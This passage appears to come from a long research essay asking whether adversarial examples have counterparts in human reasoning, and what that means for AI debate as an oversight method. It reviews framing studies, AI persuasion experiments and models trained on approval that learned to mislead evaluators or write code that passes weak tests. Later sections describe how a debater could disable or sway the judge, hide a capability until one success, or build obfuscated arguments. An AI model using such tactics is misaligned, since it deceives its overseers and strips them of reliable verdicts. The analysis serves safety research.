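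In the untimed experiments of 2023, people did respond slightly to perturbations from networks without feedback, contrary to the premise that both explanations share. But these results don't show which explanation is right. Most of them come from tasks in which, as Veerabadran and colleagues say, neither choice conflicts with what the picture shows. Feedback, knowledge and checking can all confirm that there is an omelette on the plate, but they don't help people decide which omelette looks more like a cat. The cat-or-dog task did have a right answer, but the perturbation may have caused the extra errors by obscuring the animals. The absence of a time limit also doesn't mean that people deliberated, since they had about a hundred choices to make and could move on as soon as they had clicked.

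The attacks by Gaziv and colleagues are a better test, and they worked about as well when people looked for longer. Their surrogate model also lacked feedback connections, which suggests that this lack was not the main obstacle in 2018. But those attacks used larger changes that seem to have added recognisable parts of another animal, so the question is still open for small perturbations.

### Illusions persist, but conclusions can change

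A common objection to comparing adversarial images with adversarial arguments is that image attacks exploit low-level vision. They alter edges and textures, which the visual system processes before a person can form an opinion about them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the fins at their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. But someone who learns that a calculation contains a sign error stops believing the result. If reasoning is this much easier to correct than perception, weaknesses in perception are a poor guide to weaknesses in reasoning.

 

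Someone who has measured the lines would bet that they are equal, even though they still look unequal. Likewise, the people who leaned towards "cat" never believed that the plate held a cat. But correcting the belief about the lines took a ruler, and staring at them for longer would not have been enough. Being able to withdraw a conclusion only helps people who find a reason to do so. On the questions for which people want debate, the judge has no comparable way to check, and a wrong sign in line 212 of a derivation looks much like a right one.

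In some respects perception corrects itself better than judgment does. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, point out that the visual system automatically adjusts the image on the retina to recover the layout of a scene, whereas people making decisions often fail to look past the wording of their options. They describe a testable view that people can no more overcome the effect of wording by thinking than they can overcome a visual illusion that way.

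### The same facts in different words

A *framing effect* occurs when two descriptions of the same decision lead people to choose differently. It is the closest verbal match to a perturbation that leaves a picture's content unchanged. In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), students imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Only 22 per cent chose the certain programme when it was described as one under which 400 people would die.

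If the two groups were alike, at least half of these people would have chosen differently after reading the other version. For the omelettes, the corresponding figure at the smallest perturbation size is 4 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman wrote the wording without a program to search for it, working from a theory that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose.

The effect is smaller in later samples, but still large. *Online panels in social science research* reports that 73.7 per cent of workers on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and 41.0 per cent when they read about deaths. In another online panel, the figures were 63.7 and 37.1 per cent among people who had passed a screening test. About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers said they had seen the problem before, but this made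 no detectable difference to the effect.

Neither answer to the disease problem is wrong, since both programmes save 200 people on average. The effect is therefore a bias, like the one in the omelette experiments, and not a reversal. Some readers may even have a reason to switch programmes when the wording changes. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and anyone who takes it to mean "at least 200" is right to prefer that programme.

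Another problem in the same paper does produce a clear mistake. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices to make together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. 73 per cent took the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3 per cent took the risky gain and the sure loss. Adding up each pair gives:

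| Pair | With a 25 per cent chance | With a 75 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

The unpopular pair is better by $10 whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 people the pairs already added up, all 86 chose the better one. The first group had the same numbers and could have added them, but most evidently didn't. A similar pattern appeared when another group played for real money. This supports the objection that reasoning is easy to correct, since one line of arithmetic removed the mistake, although the experimenters had to supply that line.

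### Whether more thought shrinks framing effects

LeBoeuf and Shafir tested whether people who think more are less affected by framing. They gave 365 Princeton students up to seven framing problems, showing each student only one version of each problem, and asked half of the students to justify their choices. They also measured *need for cognition*, a questionnaire score for how much a person enjoys thinking. All seven problems produced framing effects. Neither writing a justification nor enjoying thought reliably reduced them, and the only significant effect of justification was to strengthen framing in one problem. The students' answers agreed with the frame 63 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance, and the correlation between this tendency and need for cognition was 0.02.

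Asking for a short justification may not make people think much harder. LeBoeuf and Shafir mention an earlier study that had people think about a problem for 50 minutes before choosing. This reduced the framing effect in the disease problem, but a gap of 18 percentage points remained.

*Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* (Martiny-Huenger, Bieleke and colleagues, 2020) reports a more encouraging result. Participants made 54 or 78 choices about dividing up land, with small sums of real money at stake. Some had memorised a plan to think carefully whenever they had to decide, while others had planned to answer spontaneously or had no plan. In all three studies, the framing effect was smaller among those who had planned to think carefully.

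However, careful thinkers were no better at picking the option that was worth more on average, as they should have been if their reasoning were better in general. Martiny-Huenger and colleagues propose that deliberation mainly delays an answer, so that the first response to come to mind fades and others can replace it. They cite experiments in which three- and four-year-olds made fewer mistakes after a short delay, even when a distracting task kept them from thinking during it. On this account, deliberation helps when the first response is wrong but could do harm when it is right.

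Other experiments make people hurry instead of asking them to think longer. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 26 students choose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble. With one second to answer, the students gambled 11 per cent of the time when the guaranteed amount was described as money kept and 85 per cent when it was described as money lost. Without a time limit, the figures were 36 and 49 per cent.

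Several problems weaken this apparently strong evidence that time protects people. The paper's breakdown of the untimed choices by screen position gives 57 and 69 per cent for losses, which can't average to 49. The two conditions also differed in more than time. In the untimed one, the experimenters told students to consider carefully and showed them their points after every choice, while in the timed one they asked for speed and gave feedback only when somebody missed the deadline. In a second experiment, with 24 students and the two options appearing half a second apart, time pressure had no significant overall effect on framing and mattered only in combination with the order of the options.

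The wider evidence is also mixed. *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making* found larger framing effects when people thought fast. *Time to Pay Attention?* repeated that experiment with 40 adults and offers another explanation, that people in a hurry look at different information first. If so, the harm comes from incomplete reading, and someone who reads everything once may already get most of the benefit of deliberating. In a small pre-test for *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, a four-second limit made no difference. *Memory reflected in our decisions* (Corbin, McElroy and Black, 2010) even found pronounced framing effects in people with high working memory and none in people with low working memory. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) notes that studies linking framing to thinking style tend to find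 small effects and that several have weak methods.

These results suggest that extreme hurry often strengthens the framing effect, while thinking longer about a single version reduces it somewhat at best. Seeing the other version may help more, because people can then compare the two. LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 students both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart. Of those who scored high on need for cognition, 79 per cent chose the same programme both times, compared with 65 per cent of those who scored low.

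### Belief, logic and the first answer

Logic puzzles can show whether reflection prevents reversals because they have right answers, which most framing problems lack. *Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by whether it follows. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* illustrates it with two arguments that use invented words. In one, no ice creams are vons and some vons are hot, so some ice creams are not hot. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises could hold even if every ice cream were hot. In the other, no expensive things are mets and some mets are diamonds, so some diamonds are inexpensive. This conclusion follows but is hard to believe. People accept arguments like the one about ice cream more often than arguments like the one about diamonds.

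Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure increases belief bias. Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005), in *Rapid responding increases belief bias*, gave people ten seconds for each argument of this kind and found more belief bias and fewer correct answers. Evans, Handley and Bacon (2009), in *Reasoning under time pressure*, used "if–then" arguments and found that time pressure did not increase belief bias, although people drew fewer inferences overall. The form of the argument may explain the difference. The benefit of extra time on one kind of puzzle doesn't automatically extend to another, let alone to a debate about a bridge.

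In *two-response* studies, each person gives a quick first answer and then a considered one. In *Adieu Bias*, for example, participants had three seconds to answer a problem while remembering a pattern of four dots in a grid, which left them little capacity to deliberate. They then answered the same problem again without the time limit or the memory task. If deliberation were the main source of correct answers, many people should get the problem wrong at first and correct it on the second attempt.

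Deliberation removes the effect less often than one might expect. According to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, the vast majority of people who give the analytical answer after rethinking had already given it at first, and time pressure and memory load reduce such answers only slightly. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* adds that even hurried people accept valid inferences more often than invalid ones. Good judgment therefore doesn't depend entirely on having time, but people who start with a wrong answer often keep it when they think alone.

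Researchers dispute what the quick correct answers show. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* contrasts the idea that people quickly sense what is logical with the idea that they respond to surface features that happen to accompany the right answer in these puzzles. If readers rely on such features, an attacker could search for a bad argument that has the surface features of a good one. Those readers would start out wrong, which is when unaided reflection helps least.

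These puzzles are only a few lines long, and nobody optimised them to mislead. The same method could be used on persuasive texts. *Reasoning about climate change* asked people to rate their agreement with climate arguments from 0 to 100, once immediately and again after as much thought as they wanted. Repeating this with arguments optimised to persuade people of conclusions known to be false would show how many of those misled at first change their minds on reflection.

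### What a longer exchange gives the arguer

An image stays the same however long someone looks at it, and the attacker's changes can't exceed the perturbation limit ε. In a debate, extra time usually comes with extra text, which gives the judge more chances to notice an error but also gives a dishonest debater more chances to introduce one that the judge misses.

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts any given misleading claim 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and accepting one is enough to decide the verdict. With $k$ such claims, the chance that at least one succeeds is

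$$1 - 0.98^{k}$$

or about 18 per cent for 10 claims and 51 per cent for 35. This is pessimistic, because it leaves out the opponent and assumes that a judge who catches a debater in one false claim trusts the next claim as much as before. But it shows that a slower process can be less safe even if the judge is just as careful with every claim. If the time for each claim also falls, the result is worse.

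Reflection can also entrench a mistaken view. *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?* reports that people usually reason about an argument only when they find its conclusion unbelievable. A debate judge may therefore scrutinize one debater's plausible falsehood much less than the other's surprising truth. Giving the judge more time would widen this difference if the judge spent it all on the surprising claim.

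The students who saw both versions of the disease problem show another way this can happen. Those who enjoyed thinking were more consistent, but the wording had influenced their first answers as much as anyone else's. When they saw the second version, many kept a choice that the first had helped to shape. LeBoeuf and Shafir conclude that these students avoided inconsistency but were still affected by framing. A judge who values consistency could likewise spend the rest of a debate defending a verdict partly shaped by the wording of the opening statement.

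## Attacks optimised directly against human choices and beliefs

Tversky and Kahneman needed a theory of choice to write the two versions of the disease problem, but a program that can learn from people's answers doesn't need one. Several teams have built programs that steer people's choices and beliefs directly, without pictures, and some of their effects are much larger than those of the smallest image perturbations. An adversarial argument needs a text, a search that picked the text because it works on a judge, and a false conclusion. Most of these experiments lack at least one of the three, and the one whose method is closest to the image attacks uses no text.

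### Steering choices without a word

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used the same indirect method as the image attackers. They recorded people playing a simple game and fitted a small neural network, the surrogate model, to predict each player's next move from the moves and winnings so far. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against the surrogate by trial and error, rewarding it whenever the simulated player did what the experimenters wanted. They used the adversary on real people only after this training, because training it on them directly would have taken far too many games.

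The first game offered two squares, one on the left of the screen and one on the right. A player who picked a square saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each pick, the adversary decided whether each square would pay on that turn. It had to give each square exactly 25 winning turns over the game, so it couldn't make one square better than the other. Its goal was to get people to pick a square the experimenters had chosen in advance.

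The 157 people who played against the adversary picked that square 70 per cent of the time on average, against 50 per cent for an even split. By the formula used in the omelette example, the adversary determined 40 per cent of their choices, compared with 4 per cent for the smallest image perturbations.

In simulated games, the adversary placed wins on the target square early on, until the player had settled on it. It then used up the other square's wins on turns when the player was unlikely to pick that square and see them. Some simulated players tried the other square, won nothing and went straight back to the target. With these players, the adversary placed a win on the other square immediately after each failed try.

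The attack worked almost as well on real people as on the surrogate, whose simulated players had picked the target 76.4 per cent of the time. Image perturbations, as Veerabadran and colleagues stress, affected machines far more than people. The likely reason is that Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their surrogate to human choices in the same game, whereas the image networks had learned to label photographs. Their results with a second adversary, trained against a standard learning algorithm, support this explanation. It led the algorithm to pick the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but the simulated human players only 58.1 per cent of the time.

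The second game had a right answer on every turn, so it tested for reversals. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared on a tenth of the 350 turns. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and had no information about how the individual player was doing. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among people who saw the shapes in random order. Dezfouli and colleagues reasonably call any significant change in such a simple task an achievement, but the difference is about two errors in 350 turns. As with the pictures, the attack influenced people much less when they could see the right answer, although the two games differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

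In the third game, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send some of it to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the adversary chose what share to send back. One version of the adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than an adversary that repaid at random. Another version, trained instead to make the two players' totals equal, narrowed the gap between them.

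Nobody made an argument to these people, and in the first game it is hard to say that they reasoned badly. Someone who has seen the left square pay repeatedly and the right square hardly ever has good reason to prefer the left. If the players made a mistake, it was treating what they had seen as a fair sample. The liar in the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues had the same kind of power over what the judge saw. A debater who picks true facts selectively does something similar, so the players' results are relevant to debate. They show how choosing what people see can influence them, but provide almost no evidence about leading people through a bad inference.

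### Persuasion and the number of claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested real arguments in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner who was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The median discussion lasted 14 minutes. The partner was either a person or one of several leading language models, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

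The researchers went to great lengths to find strong human opponents. They offered prizes of up to £1,000, let the debaters choose the issues, and gave the debaters who returned for a second experiment a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them. The table gives the shift in agreement that each group achieved compared with the control, in points on the 100-point scale:

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
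|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | The best of 1,154 in a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in a major international competition, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with the coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

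The AI persuaders therefore moved people by about 13 points. Their lead over the coached debaters was measured within the debaters' own experiment, so it doesn't add up exactly with the other leads. Among people who had opposed the position being defended, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

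The evidence suggests that the models' advantage came from how much they wrote and how quickly, rather than from especially persuasive wording. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas an elite debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

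That is a correlation between 13 averages, and the slower models differed in speed and length as well as in the number of claims. Even if the number of claims caused the effect, it could have done so in several ways. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, and only the last is a clear weakness of judgment. It resembles the preference for longer text that Kenton and colleagues found in their model judge.

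The findings about accuracy are more worrying. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion. People were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when a larger share of the claims was false (a correlation of 0.05). They were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. These results show that readers don't detect falsehoods merely by reading them. But these people had no sources to hand and no reason to check, so we can't conclude that a motivated judge would do as badly.

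The effects had mostly faded by September 2026, when the researchers asked 2,782 of the same people for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still reliably above zero, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not. The small surviving effect makes it unlikely that people had only been telling the experimenters what they wanted to hear. The fading does little to protect a debate judge, who gives a verdict at the end of the exchange.

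The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people chose to give to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with an AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with the control. Conversations with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised them by 6.6 pence. Four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

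None of this amounts to an adversarial argument. Policy positions have no agreed correct answer, so nobody can say how many of these people moved away from the truth. Some may have heard good reasons for the first time. The models also followed written instructions to provide information, a strategy that had worked well in earlier research, and were not trained on these participants' responses.

### What happens when persuasion is the training target

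The same group had tested such training a year earlier in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Their three experiments covered 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Giving some of the models extra training in persuasion raised their persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, and better instructions raised persuasiveness by as much as 27 per cent. Both figures are relative, so a gain of 51 per cent would turn a shift of 10 points into one of about 15.

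The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models had made. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. The researchers attribute the extra persuasion to the models' ability to retrieve and deploy information quickly, which agrees with the later finding about the number of claims. If listeners respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are false, selecting text for persuasiveness does little to keep the claims true, and accuracy can fall even if nobody rewards falsehood. This is the clearest sign so far that optimising text to change people's opinions can make its claims less accurate, though it leaves open whether the conclusions were right.

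A gain of half is large for political persuasion, but it is far from the control Sohl-Dickstein fears, in which a system generates material for one particular brain. That kind of control depends on personalisation, and the evidence on personalisation is mixed. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), one research group found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, while the 2025 experiments found only small effects. Tailoring a message to a handful of personality traits is much cruder than using a good model of how somebody will respond to each sentence, so the small effects reflect the limits of present methods more than the limits of people's susceptibility.

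### Towards true beliefs and towards false ones

Conspiracy theories come closer to having known correct answers. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared models that argued against conspiracy theories (*debunking*) with models that argued for them (*bunking*). They conclude that people have no built-in resistance that makes a misleading AI less persuasive than an informative one. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that false conclusions are much harder to argue for than true ones, at least when a single persuader faces no opponent.

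Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. Debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could reverse the effect of bunking. Debunking also had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while bunking had little effect. It seems easier to raise someone's private belief in a conspiracy theory than to get them to pass it on. This might be because people hold what they publish to a higher standard, or because they are embarrassed to share the theory. Only the first explanation would reassure us about judges.

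When the researchers told the model to provide only accurate information, bunking became far less effective, so much of its persuasive power had probably come from inaccurate claims. A person who hears a fabricated fact from a partner they have no reason to distrust, and then finds the theory more credible, may be reasoning sensibly from bad evidence. An adversarial argument, in the narrow sense, requires an error of judgment. Only the effect that remains when every claim is accurate clearly fits that definition, and this experiment suggests that this remaining effect is much smaller.

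Another possible explanation is that a model told to be accurate also argues less forcefully, because it has been asked to promote a theory it would otherwise call false. One of the models, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to train a model to be as persuasive as possible using a fixed list of true facts, then measure how much it changed people's beliefs. Either way, a debate judge who can check facts takes away much of what a dishonest debater can use.

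### Training on approval

Ordinary training may push a model to persuade people even without the explicit instruction used in persuasion experiments. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way to make a raw language model a useful assistant, people rate the model's outputs, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those ratings. The first model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, this training may push the model towards the kind of wrong answer they approve.

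*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions with known answers. In the reading task, a model received a long passage and a question with two possible answers, then picked one and argued for it. An evaluator with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and an evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on test cases. The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew the programming language. They earned more for correct verdicts.

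The researchers used three different substitutes for human approval. One was a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another was a reward model fitted to the preferences of people using a public chatbot site. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table gives the results before and after training:

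| Task and training target | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9 → 58.5 per cent | 41.0 → 65.1 per cent |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 40.8 → 48.2 per cent | 46.7 → 70.2 per cent |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 31.3 → 45.7 per cent | 29.6 → 47.9 per cent |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after the models were trained. Depending on the task, between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators did worse, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. In the reading task they used the full three minutes in both conditions, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs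 and wrote slightly more tests.

Training for any target might make text more fluent and therefore harder to fault. Wen and colleagues tested this by training models on actual correctness instead of approval. Those models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. This comparison serves as a control, like the flipped perturbations in the image experiments, and it shows that much of the damage depended on what the training rewarded.

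Training made the wrong answers more convincing. In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were relevant and looked authoritative, whereas the original model's were sometimes nonsensical. The trained model also argued consistently, while the original sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. In the programming task, the trained model learned to write incorrect programs that passed the three to five tests evaluators typically wrote. One such program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, less than half the share that the original model's program passed. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their tests.

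These texts meet the definition of an adversarial argument better than anything else so far, because a search selected them, people accepted them and their conclusions were false. Nobody intended the deception. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance here.

The conditions were, however, close to the worst case for the evaluators. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which take an ordinary reader about 15 minutes. Evaluators had three minutes, so they could check only a fraction of the text, and an invented quotation had a good chance of going unnoticed. Accepting an answer after such a partial check repeats the mistake of the judge with the 300-line proof, who treats an unfinished check as a finished one. The time limit also resembles the 63-millisecond exposure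 in the first image experiment, since it makes even unoptimised errors hard to catch. Before any training, evaluators accepted two in five wrong answers in the reading task. People without a time limit had settled the right answers to the same questions, so the full passages contained enough evidence to answer them.

The models are also old and small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters each, and it isn't clear how the results would change with stronger ones. A stronger model is right more often, which leaves fewer wrong answers to approve, but those that remain may be harder to spot. The direction of the effect is the finding that carries over most safely. When approval doesn't match correctness, training on approval can make evaluators worse at their job without anybody noticing, because the approval rate goes up.

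### From a model judge to a human reader

In language, the exact counterpart of the image experiments would be a text optimised to fool a model judge and then shown to human readers. The experiment by Wen and colleagues partly fits this description. Its training used reward models and simple tests in place of the people who judged the outputs at the end, and what fooled these substitutes also fooled people.

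In the programming task, the two simplest tests were a good substitute for a human evaluator. Their verdict had a correlation of 0.59 with an evaluator's verdict, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. Actual correctness had a lower correlation with an evaluator's verdict, at 0.49. The training could exploit the gap between 0.59 and 0.49, which reflects whatever makes a program look right to people without making it right.

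A harder test of transfer would use a model judge that nobody had fitted to human opinions. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such a judge for school mathematics problems. This *verifier* was a small language model that learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones using the known answers. A much larger model, the *prover*, wrote the solutions. It earned a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when in its helpful role, and with incorrect solutions when in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest deceptive solutions.

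The sneaky solutions changed a lot over the rounds. An early one answers a problem about how many of 120 glasses of lemonade remain after 60 per cent are sold. It dwells on the meaning of the word "lemonade" and on pressure from relatives. That round's verifier scored it highly, but it would hardly fool a person. A later one concerns two flatmates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. Paint costs $50 a gallon, and each gallon covers 400 square feet. They need 2.875 gallons, so they should buy three and pay $75 each. The solution sets out every step properly but miscalculates 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, so it concludes that they need four gallons and should pay $100 each.

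This closely parallels results in vision, where attacks became meaningful to people once the surrogate was adversarially trained. Training each new verifier on earlier deceptions is also a form of adversarial training, and it seems to have had the same effect, because once nonsense no longer fooled the verifier, only more human errors were left.

When Kirchner and colleagues showed the sneaky solutions to human checkers, the checkers were right relatively often, but less often with each round of training. This result comes from a pilot study that the researchers themselves call potentially flawed. It had only ten checkers. They had one minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or boredom could have produced the same decline. The pilot also tested solutions from a prover rewarded only for a high score from the verifier, whether or not the answer was correct.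 The checkers' accuracy on these solutions did not change significantly from round to round.

This project provides better evidence about honest text. In the main randomised study, 75 checkers judged almost 16,000 solutions, with 45 seconds for each. As the helpful prover was trained, checkers judged its solutions faster and more accurately, so training that made solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people to check. The researchers also tested a prover trained only to get the right answer, without a verifier. Its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible, and the checkers' accuracy fell. Text can therefore become hard for people to judge even when the model is not trained to convince them.

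Even if a larger study confirmed the decline with sneaky solutions, it would not show that people and models share a peculiar weakness. Anyone in a hurry would find it hard to spot a single wrong division in a tidy solution, and a search that removes obvious errors will leave such errors behind whether the judge is a person or a model. The image researchers had a similar problem. They had to distinguish perturbations that merely degraded an image from those that pushed people towards a particular answer, and they did so using flipped perturbations and aeroplane images. For text, an experimenter could write pairs of wrong solutions with the same error in the same place and the same number of steps, then have a program reword one of each pair to raise a model judge's score and the other to lower it. If unhurried readers accepted the first kind more often, the effect of the wording would have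 transferred from the model to people.

Until somebody does this, the experiments suggest that transfer from a model judge to human readers depends heavily on what the model learned from. Reward models fitted to people's verdicts led to wrong answers that many more people accepted, at least when they had three minutes to decide. A verifier fitted to correct answers had a weak and doubtful effect. The surrogate judge that Irving and colleagues propose for debate would learn to predict human verdicts, as the reward models did.

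## Whether an opposing debater protects the judge

Nobody in the image experiments told the viewers how the pictures had been altered. If someone had shown them the original photograph beside the altered one and circled the differences, viewers choosing between "cat" and "dog" would rarely have chosen wrongly. In a debate, one system can earn its reward by similarly showing the judge how the other is misleading them, so having an opponent may matter more than having extra viewing time or using words instead of images. In Tversky and Kahneman's gambles, one line of arithmetic from someone else was likewise enough to correct the mistake.

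An opposing debater would have helped less with the omelettes. A person told that both pictures show the same omelette still has to choose one, and the perturbations are still the only difference between them. An opponent can prevent a reversal by producing evidence that settles a question, but some questions have none. Irving and colleagues would let a debater win by showing that nobody can answer the question, which would be the right verdict on the omelettes.

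### Pointing at one line

A judge working alone on the 300-line calculation has to check every line or trust the unchecked ones. With a competent opponent, the judge only has to check line 212, because the opponent points it out. Irving and colleagues apply this idea to a much larger problem, a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some enormous limit. Alice claims to know the total and must also give the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. She then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The same halving would narrow 300 lines to one in nine steps.

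The rules also make it risky to tell many lies. One exposed flaw is enough to defeat an argument, even if the debater made other points that sound convincing. Suppose Bob can expose any given falsehood half the time, independently of the others. A debater who tells ten of them then gets away with all ten about once in a thousand debates. Without an opponent, each extra falsehood only improves the debater's chances. But Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find the one-flaw rule unnatural and be tempted to keep believing the convincing points.

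Making the lying debater commit to one answer also helps protect the judge. In the digit experiment, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, compared with 74.4 per cent when the liar could change its answer during the game.

Irving and colleagues also built a game for people that resembles an image experiment with an opponent. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each player may reveal one pixel. If the honest player says a small patch is the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass. The honest player can answer that grass would also show green above or below the patch. Irving and colleagues played the game only informally, but they found it extremely difficult to lie when the players knew the game.

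### An attack on the judge

These safeguards work only if the judge keeps listening. Irving and colleagues also consider text that overrides the judge's reasoning. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to do this, so they would keep statements short. An attack would then take several turns, and Bob could win by pointing it out before it was complete. They would also watch for a debater that suddenly wins every time it speaks first, though they concede that a system might hide the ability until a single success would achieve its goal.

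In a discussion of this proposal, AI safety researchers pointed out that it assumes exposing an attempt to confuse the judge is easier than confusing the judge. One of them compared the judge to a computer with a *buffer overflow*, a bug that lets an overlong message overwrite part of the program reading it. Once the attacker's code is running, a warning from someone else is useless, because the program that should have read the warning is no longer in control. Bob's warnings would be equally useless if Alice disabled the judge in this way.

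The objection is logically sound, and the 2018 paper offers little against it except the guess about short sentences. How much it matters depends on whether such sentences exist for people, and the experiments on images and persuasion show no sign of them.

A weaker version of the attack seems more realistic. Alice might tell the judge early on that Bob will accuse her of manipulation because he has no better reply. The judge can still listen to Bob, but discounts the warning that the safeguard relies on. Because honest and dishonest debaters can both accuse their opponents of manipulation, the judge still has to work out which accusation is true.

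### When neither side can find the flaw

Experiments with human debaters revealed a different problem. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, even though neither could find the mistake. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

One simple example uses a 617-digit number known not to be prime. Bob, who is honest, relies on a test that shows this without finding any factors. Alice answers that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors are. Alice can likewise say that Bob's proof must contain an error somewhere. The judge sees two complicated arguments, and each debater says the other's contains a mistake but can't locate it.

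In this example, a judge might notice that Bob's proof is a much easier kind of proof than Alice's. The researchers had more trouble with physics problems. They could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying, and they found no feature that reliably distinguished these from honest arguments. Honest arguments can also be long and fail if a single step is wrong.

When nobody can point to the flaw, the judge can only check steps at random. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 20 of them finds the error 2 per cent of the time. If 100 of them are wrong, checking 20 finds at least one error about 88 per cent of the time. Random checks can therefore support an argument only if its conclusion would still hold despite a few errors.

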